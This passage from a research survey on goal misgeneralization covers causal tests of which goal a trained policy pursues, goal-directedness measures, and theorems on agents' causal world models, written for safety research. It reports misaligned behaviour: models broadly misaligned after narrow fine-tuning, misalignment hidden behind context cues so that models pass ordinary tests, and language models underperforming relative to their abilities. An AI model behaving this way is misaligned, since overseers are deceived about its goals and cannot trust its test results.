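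Another reply is that the causal structure is the most compact explanation of a large and varied data set, so a model that has to explain more data would gradually drop accidental patterns. This works only if the data include cases that contradict those patterns. The two-ended level has no such cases in training, and the coin rule is no more compact than the wall rule.

A third reply is that further training, especially in the deployment environment, would correct any remaining confusion. The researchers who make the original argument consider this the most important open question. They worry that further training might only replace old correlations with new ones, or come too late if the model's own actions change its situation quickly.

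Recent evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Of the two Qwen-based Skywork models, which were trained the same way, the larger preferred a user's wrong answer 24% of the time and the smaller 43%. The AllenAI model also has 8 billion parameters but did so 58% of the time, so size is not the only factor.

The robot policies give a more direct test of further training, because developers build them on large pretrained models and then train them on demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues increased the demonstrations from 25% to 100% of the original set, success on changes that required a different action stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and the policy's average success when objects had swapped places rose from 36% to 59%.

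The scenes also had to look different enough. In an early version, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. On a real robot arm, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 400, training on varied layouts raised success at new positions from 3 out of 40 attempts to 35.

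## Interventional tests of which goal a policy pursues

Researchers found out what the robot policies had learned by changing the scene and recording which task the arm then carried out. The same approach directly tests for goal misgeneralization. A policy that competently pursues an unintended goal should reach that goal wherever the testers put it, and should still reach it when they change only how difficult that is.

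### Forcing the coin and the wall apart

The test has four steps:

1. Name the intended goal and at least one candidate proxy.
2. Set the two independently, including cases where no single course of action satisfies both.
3. Score the policy's behaviour against each goal.
4. Vary what only skill should respond to, such as the layout, the obstacles and the starting position, and check whether the scores hold.

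In the two-ended level, the testers put the coin at one end and the wall at the other, using both arrangements equally often. This is an intervention on both C and W, so neither the training rule C = W nor the coin tosses used in deployment affect the test levels. The policy's score for a goal is the share of levels in which it picks that goal's end.

| Policy | Score against the coin | Score against the wall | Average deployment reward |
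|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wall-follower | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broken policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Deployment reward did not separate the wall-follower from the broken policy because the average includes levels where the two goals agree. The forced setting excludes those levels. It also needs few trials, since the broken policy has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the wall's end in all of ten trials.

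The forced levels alone can't distinguish a policy that follows the wall from one that avoids the coin. Both score 0 and 1 on them, because a coin-avoider has nowhere to go but the wall's end. Levels that put the coin and the wall together at one end distinguish them, since the wall-follower runs to the two objects and the coin-avoider runs to the empty end.

On the forced levels, the two scores always add up to 1, so the wall score is redundant. It becomes useful when the policy can fail to reach either end. Suppose the testers add a gap that the agent has to jump. A wall-follower that falls in scores 0 on both goals, while one that clears the gap scores 0 on the coin and 1 on the wall, so only the wall score differs between them. If the wall score stays at 1 with gaps in new places and from new starting points, the agent's skill has carried over.

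Testers can use the same method to find out which of two proxies a policy pursues. Langosco and colleagues tested an agent in CoinRun with a permeable end wall, and in all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This rules out the wall as the policy's goal. The training method also produces a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, and its estimates, however, were highest just before the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different proxies, so a test of an agent's actions may not show what other parts of the system have learned.

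The testers must also be able to score the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have the same report but no record of sunshine. They want the system's honest best guess about the sunshine, and the proxy goal is to give whatever answer they would judge correct. To tell the two goals apart, the developers need cases where their judgement is wrong, and they can't recognise those cases without another way to check the sunshine.

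### Choices between pairs of objects

Brown and Young ran a much larger test of this kind in mazes. They tested which object each of their 108 agents chose in all 276 test pairs, rather than naming one proxy in advance.

The experimenters placed the walls, the objects and the starting position at random, so the layout varied along with the choice. They also recorded how often an agent reached neither object within 200 steps. An agent that reaches neither may be lost or may not be interested in either object. If it can find its training goal in similar mazes, that would suggest it was not interested.

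The scores that summarise an agent's choices have an exact meaning. If v(A) is the score of object A, the agent chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(v(B) − v(A)))

When two objects have equal scores, the agent is predicted to choose each one 50% of the time, and when one object's score is 2 higher, the agent is predicted to choose it 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more common choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This directional accuracy is averaged over 298 agents, including 190 from runs that could have a distractor object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often. Agents that had lost their skills and wandered at random would not have shown such orderly preferences.

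The agents generally preferred shape to colour, but this depended on the particular features. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The researchers point out that image-recognition networks of the type they used are known to favour shape. Black may have had so little influence because the maze walls were also black.

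Goals from earlier training can persist through later training. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature at the expense of the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Someone who examined only the last stage of training would therefore miss likely proxies.

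### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also built a model, *latent policy gradients*, that predicts an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. The model has ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, which determine the value of every object. For each stage of training, the model adjusts these numbers in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely. An object's value is relative to reaching nothing, which has a value of 0.

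If a stage without distractors continues until the values settle, training on a goal g changes the value of any object o to

v(o) = v₀(o) + (K(o, g) / K(g, g)) × (m − v₀(g))

Here v₀ is the value before the stage, K measures how similar the network treats two objects as being, and m is the value that a goal ends up with, about 1.43 in the fitted model. The goal itself always reaches m, and other objects rise more if they are more similar to it. Putting the published parameters into this formula gives the following values after a single stage:

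| Training goal | Blue object of the same shape | Red object of the other shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.57 | Red diamond: −0.94 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: −0.24 | Red cross: −0.04 |

The model therefore predicts that an agent trained on the red cross will choose the blue cross over the red diamond about 82% of the time when it reaches either. An agent trained on the red diamond should choose the red cross over the blue diamond about 55% of the time. Both predictions match the direction of the agents' measured preferences.

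The researchers compared the model with simpler versions. The loss in this table measures the gap between predicted and observed choice frequencies, and a perfect prediction would score 0.

| Version | Loss on training histories left out of the fit | Loss on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
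| No influence of one feature on another | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that uses only the last stage does much worse than the full model, which supports the finding that earlier goals persist. The order of the stages matters less overall. Fitting separate scores to each agent's observed choices gives a loss of about 0.092, so the model could still improve.

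This is the most direct evidence so far that researchers can predict which proxy an agent will adopt, though only within one kind of maze, network and training algorithm. Each agent had a single random seed. In the earlier experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, agents that differed only in their seeds made different choices, which a model based on training history alone could not predict.

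### How well a goal explains behaviour

The scores above measure how often a policy reaches a given target. A related group of methods measures *goal-directedness*, usually by how well a goal predicts the policy's actions. One of these, the agents-and-devices test, needs a prior over possible rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids the prior by considering one candidate goal at a time or by taking the best-fitting goal in a set.

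They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a candidate goal U, they consider policies that choose an action a with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of U after a). The number β sets how reliably the policy pursues the goal, and β = 0 means choosing at random. MEG is the best average prediction that any β gives, compared with guessing:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

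where n is the number of possible actions. In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best β predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese gets 0.69, which is log 2 and the maximum for a choice between two actions.

This example is almost the two-ended level, so MEG is easy to work out there:

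| Levels | Candidate goal | Coin-follower | Wall-follower | Broken policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Coin or wall | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Deployment | Coin | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment | Wall | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Forced apart | Coin or wall | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Either goal explains all three policies perfectly in training, but MEG separates the policies in deployment. On the forced levels, it fails to separate the coin-follower from the wall-follower because it ignores the direction of the effect. A policy that always misses a goal is as predictable as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that MEG could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance. The wall-follower would then get −0.69 for the coin.

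MEG can also show that a goal narrower than the reward explains a policy better. In a small grid game, widening the goal region from one square to four lowered MEG for the actual reward, because doing well on an easier task is weaker evidence that the policy pursues that reward. MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares.

MEG depends on the situations in which it is measured, as the table shows. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, since only a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after the environment changes, but they leave this for future work. MEG also depends on the choice of variables, so a policy may appear to have no goal only because the variable it pursues was not recorded.

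### Language models and their capabilities

A low score against a goal may also mean that the policy can't do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score given its capabilities − random score)

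On the forced levels, with a capability score of 1, GD toward the coin is 1 for the coin-follower, 0 for the broken policy and −1 for the wall-follower. For the blind wall-follower in deployment, the best possible score equals the random score, so the formula divides by zero. An undefined result is reasonable here because the blind agent can't aim at a coin it can't see.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that the model could repeat as often as it liked. The researchers also had each model estimate the height of a single block as a separate task, and used its errors there to simulate how tall a tower it could build. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was one step in a larger task, and most built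 shorter towers than their abilities allowed. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped only partly.

These scores concern only the goal in the prompt. The paper notes that developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. A low GD score could therefore come from a lack of effort or from another goal that no one tested.

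Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the four-step test. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B grids written out as text and had it move to a goal square one step at a time. They then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, which are changes that should affect only the model's skill. None made a statistically significant difference to its performance.

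Arghal and colleagues then tested whether a useless key would distract the agent. In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, against 75.5% in matched grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind this gap could easily be chance. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, this is another case of a proxy that comes from earlier training, although its effect was weak when the key lay off the best route.

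The agent also made more mistakes in larger and denser grids. To find out whether it made these mistakes because it was not pursuing the goal, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, though some would be right by chance because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map, but it does not show what caused any particular error.

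### What a pass leaves open

Even an agent that has fully mastered its training environment may be unpredictable in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, 60% of patients do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. The system knows these rates and how they relate to blood pressure. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the system has observed:

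| Model the system might have | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system that picks the better treatment would choose differently depending on its model, and its past behaviour doesn't show which model it has. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when observers can rule out a choice, which is more likely when the new condition was already common in training. Testing the system on patients who take the drug would show which treatment it picks for them, but its choice could become uncertain again after the next change to the environment.

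*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the stronger position that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internal states. The four-step test does not require such a measurement. It records which objects a policy reaches when they are in different places, so two observers who disagree about whether the policy really has a goal can still agree on the scores.

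The scores can rule a goal in or out only if the testers named it as a candidate. If a coin-follower passes, the test shows that it doesn't pursue the wall, but it may be pursuing some feature that coins share with other objects. An agent that always runs left scores 0.5 against both the coin and the wall, the same as the broken policy, although it reaches the left end every time.

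## Proxy goals missing from the modeller's graph

The agent that always runs left behaves consistently, but neither the coin score nor the wall score measures that behaviour. The CoinRun graph, E → C → R ← A, has a similar gap because it has only one variable, E, for the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the policy went through it and kept going right, while the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall.

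The actor and critic differed although they shared most of their network. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also measured how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The end wall appeared to affect it at least as much as the coin did, though they caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

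E therefore merges two variables, the wall's position and the direction "right". The policy depended on the direction, while the critic depended on the wall's position. A modeller who kept E as one variable could not describe this difference.

### A third cue in the two-ended level

Suppose each two-ended level also has a lamp at one end. In training the lamp is always at the wall's end, which is also the coin's end. In deployment a separate fair toss decides which end it is at. The designers think of the lamp as decoration and leave it out of their graph.

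A lamp-follower earns full reward in training. If the testers force the coin and the wall apart, its scores depend on what happens to the lamp, which they are not controlling deliberately:

| Lamp's position on the forced levels | Score against the coin | Score against the wall | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by its own toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | Capability failure |
| Always with the wall | 0 | 1 | The policy follows the wall |
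| Always with the coin | 1 | 0 | The policy follows the coin |

All three conclusions are wrong. With the lamp placed at random, the lamp-follower scores the same as the broken policy, although it runs to the lamp every time. With the lamp always at the wall, the testers blame the wrong proxy, as they would in CoinRun with a solid wall. The last case is the most dangerous because the policy passes. The testers would expect a deployment reward of 1, but the policy would get 1/2.

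The comparison of agent and device mixtures has the same weakness. If the only candidate rewards are for the coin and the wall, 14 of the 16 patterns of choices that the lamp-follower might produce on the four arrangements have probability 0 under the agent mixture. Adding a reward for the lamp gives eight arrangements and 256 devices. If each of the three rewards has a prior of 1/3, the lamp-follower's choices have probability 1/3 under the agent mixture and 1/256 under the device mixture, which favours classifying it as an agent by a factor of about 85.

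Testers who don't know about the lamp could still notice one warning sign. If they have listed only the coin and the wall, deployment levels with the two together look to them just like training levels. On these levels, a coin-follower or wall-follower still picks the shared end every time, but the lamp-follower now picks it only half the time. A frozen policy that changes its behaviour on apparently familiar levels must depend on something unlisted. That missing item need not be a goal, though, because the broken policy's rate also drops from 1 to 0.5 on these levels, where the backgrounds are new.

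### Why the diagram doesn't reveal the cue

A selection node can only point at a variable in the graph. The designers froze the policy, so their diagram has S → C but no selection node at the agent's choice, A. This diagram is wrong for the lamp-follower. When the coin and the wall are on the left, the probability that it runs left falls from 1 in training to 1/2 in deployment, so a diagram with only the coin, the wall and the choice also needs S → A. That arrow would suggest that the agent had changed, when the change was in the lamp. Adding the lamp to the graph, with S → lamp → A, shows this correctly.

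Nothing in the notation prompts the designers to add the lamp to the graph. Richens and Everitt, whose theorem concerns agents that adapt to many shifts, describe a standard way to represent interventions, which adds one extra node for each variable already in the model. They note that some shifts, including a change in the set of variables, are not naturally interventions. A new kind of object that appears only in deployment might be such a case. The lamp is slightly different, since it was there all along and someone could have moved it. Richens and Everitt argue that a set of variables containing all the common causes always exists, but this doesn't help a modeller who has not found it, and the worked example of their proof starts from a known set.

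The problem also arises outside machine learning. The philosopher Dong points out in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that the standard framework has no procedure for checking whether the chosen variables are suitable. Dong's example is total cholesterol, which is mainly the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A medium total can come from medium amounts of both or from high LDL and low HDL, so "set total cholesterol to medium" doesn't identify a single intervention. Even without confounding or random error, a trial that found less heart disease at medium totals than at high ones would not identify a single effect of total cholesterol.

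"Move the end of the level" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean moving the wall, changing the direction in which the level runs, or both. Dong adds that whether an intervention is well-defined depends on the effect of interest. E works well for predicting whether an agent finishes an ordinary CoinRun level, but not for identifying which feature of the end the agent responds to.

### Listing more variables

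The obvious remedy is a longer list of cues, though the hard part is thinking of them. Testing a long list takes little extra work, because the testers can place each cue by its own coin toss and score the policy against all of them on the same levels. A policy that picks ends at random has about one chance in a million of matching a given cue on all of 20 levels. With a thousand cues, the chance of even one false match is about one in a thousand.

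Brown and Young could list every feature of the test objects, four colours and six shapes, because they had built the mazes. Using more than ten parameters did not improve their model of the agents' preferences, and eight did as well as ten, so the list was about the right size for that small world. But a list can look complete and still be too coarse. In their experiments with the yellow gem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek could make sense of many agents' choices only after they split "colour" into the red, green and blue values of each pixel.

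Even in a simple maze, few people might think to include a useful variable. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went toward the corner. The researchers tried to predict the agent's choice from measurements of 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the two places diverged. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. Six of the 11 measurements beat that figure individually, and three distances together reached 82.4%.

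One of the three predictors was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. It predicted the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps to the cheese, although the mouse can't walk through walls. A graph with only the cheese's position and the corner as possible goals would omit this dependence, and the policy would look erratic. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so even the longer list was probably incomplete.

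A list of variables doesn't settle how finely to divide them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a mouse that runs to cheese. The mouse might want this piece or any piece, want to eat it now or later, or just want to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and the paper argues that it is generally very hard to tell which of the two an agent has. The lamp-follower might likewise be following lamps, bright objects or anything yellow. Distinguishing these goals requires levels in which each would lead to different behaviour.

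### Learning variables from images

A more ambitious remedy is to construct the variables from raw data. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) define the *visual cause* of a behaviour as a variable that sorts images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if replacing one with the other, with everything else unchanged, leaves the probability of the behaviour the same.

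In their example, images may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The horizontal bar influences the behaviour. The vertical bar only accompanies a hidden factor that influences it. Suppose the behaviour has a base rate of 0.1, the horizontal bar adds 0.4, and the hidden factor, present half the time, adds 0.3:

| Image contains | Behaviour rate when the image occurs naturally | Behaviour rate when someone edits the image to look like this |
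|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Observation sorts the images into four classes, while editing them gives only two, which differ in whether the horizontal bar is present. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in almost all cases, images with the same natural rate of the behaviour also have the same effect on it, so an experimenter needs to test only one image from each observed class. The exceptions are exact coincidences. If the hidden factor also added 0.4, for example, the vertical-only and horizontal-only images would both have a natural rate of 0.5 and would form one observed class, despite their different effects.

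This definition suits a frozen policy. If the policy's choice depends only on the image, no hidden factor can influence both the image and the choice, so the policy makes the same choice whether an image is observed or produced by editing. The visual cause of the lamp-follower's choice is a variable with two values, lamp on the left and lamp on the right, even if nobody has listed the lamp as a variable. But on training images, the coin-follower, the wall-follower and the lamp-follower all produce the same two classes, so the testers still need images in which the three objects are apart. Someone also has to recognise that the classes differ in the lamp's position. The broken policy also has a visual cause, made up of details of the background.

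*Causal representation learning* tries to recover the variables that generated the data, such as the positions of objects in a video. The main difficulty is *identifiability*, meaning whether the data determine the variables or several sets of variables fit equally well. In the training levels of the two-ended game, the coin, the wall and the lamp are always at the same end. One variable with two values describes all their positions, so a learner has no reason, based on the data, to split it into three.

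Methods that do identify variables need extra information or assumptions. *QCC-WM* (2026) mentions two such methods. CITRIS uses sequences of observations and a record of which variables someone intervened on, so it helps only if a person already knows what they were changing. BISCUIT does not need this record but assumes that each interaction has an unknown on-or-off form. In the two-ended level, episodes in which something moved only the lamp could provide the missing evidence, but training contains none. A complete set of environment variables would give the testers a better list to work through, but it would not show which variables the policy uses.

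### Variables inside the network

A policy that follows the lamp must process the lamp's position somewhere, so another approach is to look for candidate variables inside the network. In the maze agent, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little other information.

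The researchers could often steer the mouse toward a part of the maze by raising the matching number in one channel, one of 32,768 numbers at that layer. On small mazes with no cheese, a measure of how reliably the mouse headed for the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

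This is strong evidence that the cheese's position is a variable inside this policy. However, the researchers found the channels by looking for activity at the cheese, so they had already listed the variable. *Linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, have the same limitation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the probes predict two concepts, both chosen by the researchers, for each square of a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers compared them with probes that received only the raw observation, to check that the agent had represented the concepts and the probes had not worked them out themselves. This control guards against finding a concept that the agent doesn't represent, but researchers can't use it to discover concepts they haven't thought of.

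An agent's internal activity may also lack the variable that the designers care about most. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. The researchers then trained separate helpers, on the test levels, to decide when to call the expert. A helper that received the game image called 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. A helper that received only the agent's internal activity called 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, mainly near ledges.

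Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since many coins in the test levels were on ledges and a helper could do well without information about the coin. If they are right, a graph built from this agent's internal features would have no node for the intended goal. The maze agent may differ because the cheese moved within a region during training, so the cheese's position was worth tracking.

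*Sparse autoencoders* come closest to finding variables without a list drawn up in advance. These are separate networks that learn to represent another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to a small agent that had to work out, from feedback, a hidden rule for matching shapes to buckets. The features corresponded to general concepts in the task and to specific strategies, such as trying one bucket and switching if it was wrong. But the researchers knew the two possible rules beforehand and could check the features against them. Recognising an unexpected goal among the features of a large network is much harder.

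The features may also belong to the autoencoder rather than the network it imitates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that two networks can produce the same outputs by different internal methods, so a substitute model may contain features that the original lacks. It asks whether researchers who find no sign of deception in the substitute could call the original safe. One safeguard is to treat the features as nodes of a causal graph and check that changing each one in the original network has the predicted effect, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese channels. This can confirm the nodes in the graph, but it would not reveal a missing lamp feature.

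### Language models

In a language model, the missing variable may be a general disposition rather than an object. Brown and Young cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., *Nature*, January 2026), which found that training a language model further on a narrow task can make it misaligned much more broadly. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

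The training examples were bad, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, where the feedback is correct, but the modelling problem is the same. Someone drawing a graph of the training would probably include the request, the code and whether the code was secure. One way to explain the broader change is to add a variable for a disposition that the training strengthened and that influences both the code and the other answers. Without that variable, the graph has no path from training on code to answers on other subjects. A tester who checked only the model's code would miss the change in those answers.

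Brown and Young also cite a 2026 follow-up, *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, which reports that common countermeasures can hide this kind of misalignment behind cues in the context, so that the model behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when the cue is present. If the cue isn't on the testers' list, their tests can miss the misalignment, just as tests that always leave the lamp next to the coin can't show which of the two the agent is pursuing.

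## What theorems about agents' causal models establish

Tests cover only the levels and cues that someone thought to try, so general results about how agents respond to change would be useful. Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know if it does well after many changes of environment. Bellot and colleagues ask what an agent will prefer after a change, given only observations of it from before the change. Both papers use causal models but treat the agent's goal differently, which limits what each can show about goal misgeneralization.

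### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt describe a task as a causal graph of the environment with two extra variables, the agent's decision and a utility that plays the role of the reward. Their theorem is about agents that do well after every *local intervention*. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, shifting an object by a fixed distance or swapping left and right. Hiding some of the agent's inputs also counts, as does any mixture in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

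Suppose an agent chooses the best policy after each of these interventions. From the agent's policies alone, someone who knows the utility function and the list of variables can then work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent is imperfect but its regret never exceeds δ, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

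The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not influence any variable that affects the utility. This excludes most games, where moves change the situation.
- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The variables include every common cause, and each has a finite number of values.
- The utility function stays the same after every intervention, and the observer knows it.

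The exceptions depend on exact coincidences. For example, a variable might affect only the spread of another variable, without changing any policy's average utility.

The original two-ended level violates the second assumption. The agent sees both objects, and running to the coin is best wherever the designers place them, so the coin-follower needs no model of how levels are made. The theorem does apply to a version in which the agent picks an end before seeing the level and knows only how someone has interfered with it.

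### Finding a probability from a switch in behaviour

The proof locates the point where the agent's choice changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The agent switches where the treatments' expected utilities are equal, and solving that equation gives its implicit estimates of their effects.

In the blindfolded game, suppose someone puts the wall on the left by hand, and let p be the probability that the coin is then on the left too. Then p is 1 if the coin follows the wall and 1/2 if it doesn't, and the training records fit both values.

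To find p, the observer uses a mixture. With probability q, someone puts the wall on the left and leaves the coin to its usual rule. Otherwise, they put the coin on the right. The coin is on the left with probability qp, so the best choice switches from right to left at

q = 1 / (2p)

| What happens when someone puts the wall on the left | p | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The coin always follows it | 1 | Left if q is above 1/2 |
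| The coin is also on the left 70% of the time | 0.7 | Left if q is above 5/7 |
| The coin ignores it | 1/2 | Right for every q below 1 |

An agent that always chooses well must therefore behave differently depending on whether the coin follows the wall. The observer can find the switching point by trying random values of q and recording how often the agent goes right.

The middle row uses the numbers from an example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). They describe the agent's utility as a logical AND, but their calculation is for an agent that scores 1 when its decision matches the hidden variable. Repeating the procedure with the other variable set to its opposite value gives 0.1 instead of 0.7, so that variable must be a cause of the hidden one.

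For a larger graph, the proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works upstream. To learn what causes a given variable, the observer uses interventions to set all the others and changes them one at a time. This step relies on the second assumption, which guarantees that some intervention will make the agent change its decision.

An agent with some regret may not switch at exactly the optimal point. If p is 0.7 and the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1, the agent may switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79. The observer's estimate of p could then be anything from 0.64 to 0.78, and the observer could miss a causal influence too weak to stand out from that error. Richens and Everitt also tested the method in simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each, and found that it could recover the causal models.

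An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections to the way the result is presented. First, the theorem assumes that the agent is told about each intervention, whereas a real agent would have to detect it through its senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge the easier task requires is also necessary for the harder one. Second, "world model" suggests a component inside the agent that the agent consults. The theorem shows only that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, which leaves open how the agent makes them.

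### The same model serves any goal

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Someone with the correct causal model can work out the best policy after any change to its mechanisms, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. Learning an approximate causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for adapting with low regret.

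The converse holds for any utility, so the same causal model would help an agent find either the wall or the coin. The theorem is therefore about capability, with regret measured against a given utility. If an agent has low regret under the designers' utility after all these interventions, it has not misgeneralized its goal in any of them. The theorem does not apply to an agent with high regret, whether the fault is in its goal or its skill.

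An observer who is wrong about the agent's utility can reconstruct the wrong model. Suppose p is 0.6 and the agent knows this, but it values a coin on the left at 1.5 and a coin on the right at 1. In the mixture, going left is worth 0.9q and going right is worth 1 − 0.6q, so the agent switches at q = 2/3. An observer who assumes that all coins are worth the same would conclude from this switch point that p is 0.75.

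In this simple case, the observer could find the mistake by placing the coin directly, on the left with probability q and on the right otherwise. The agent's beliefs about how the coin is usually placed would then not matter. The agent would switch at q = 0.4 instead of 1/2, revealing its preference for the left. But the observer would first have to suspect that the assumed utility was wrong.

Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot adapt reliably, if several causal models fit its training data. However many levels it trained on, no learner could tell from records of the two-ended level which end to choose in the blindfolded game after someone moves the wall.

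*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), a later paper also by Ceriscioli and Mohan, drops the assumption that decisions do not influence the environment. It proves a version of the theorem without that assumption and applies it to tasks with several decisions and incomplete observations. It also identifies conditions under which one adaptable agent provides enough information to compute the best policies for other agents in the same environment. The algorithm in their shorter paper still requires the full utility function.

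### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. The agent receives a goal as part of its input, such as reaching a certain place and then taking a certain action, or completing either of two such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is capable if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

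Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for depth 5,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate would need depth 50,001 for the 0.01 bound. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

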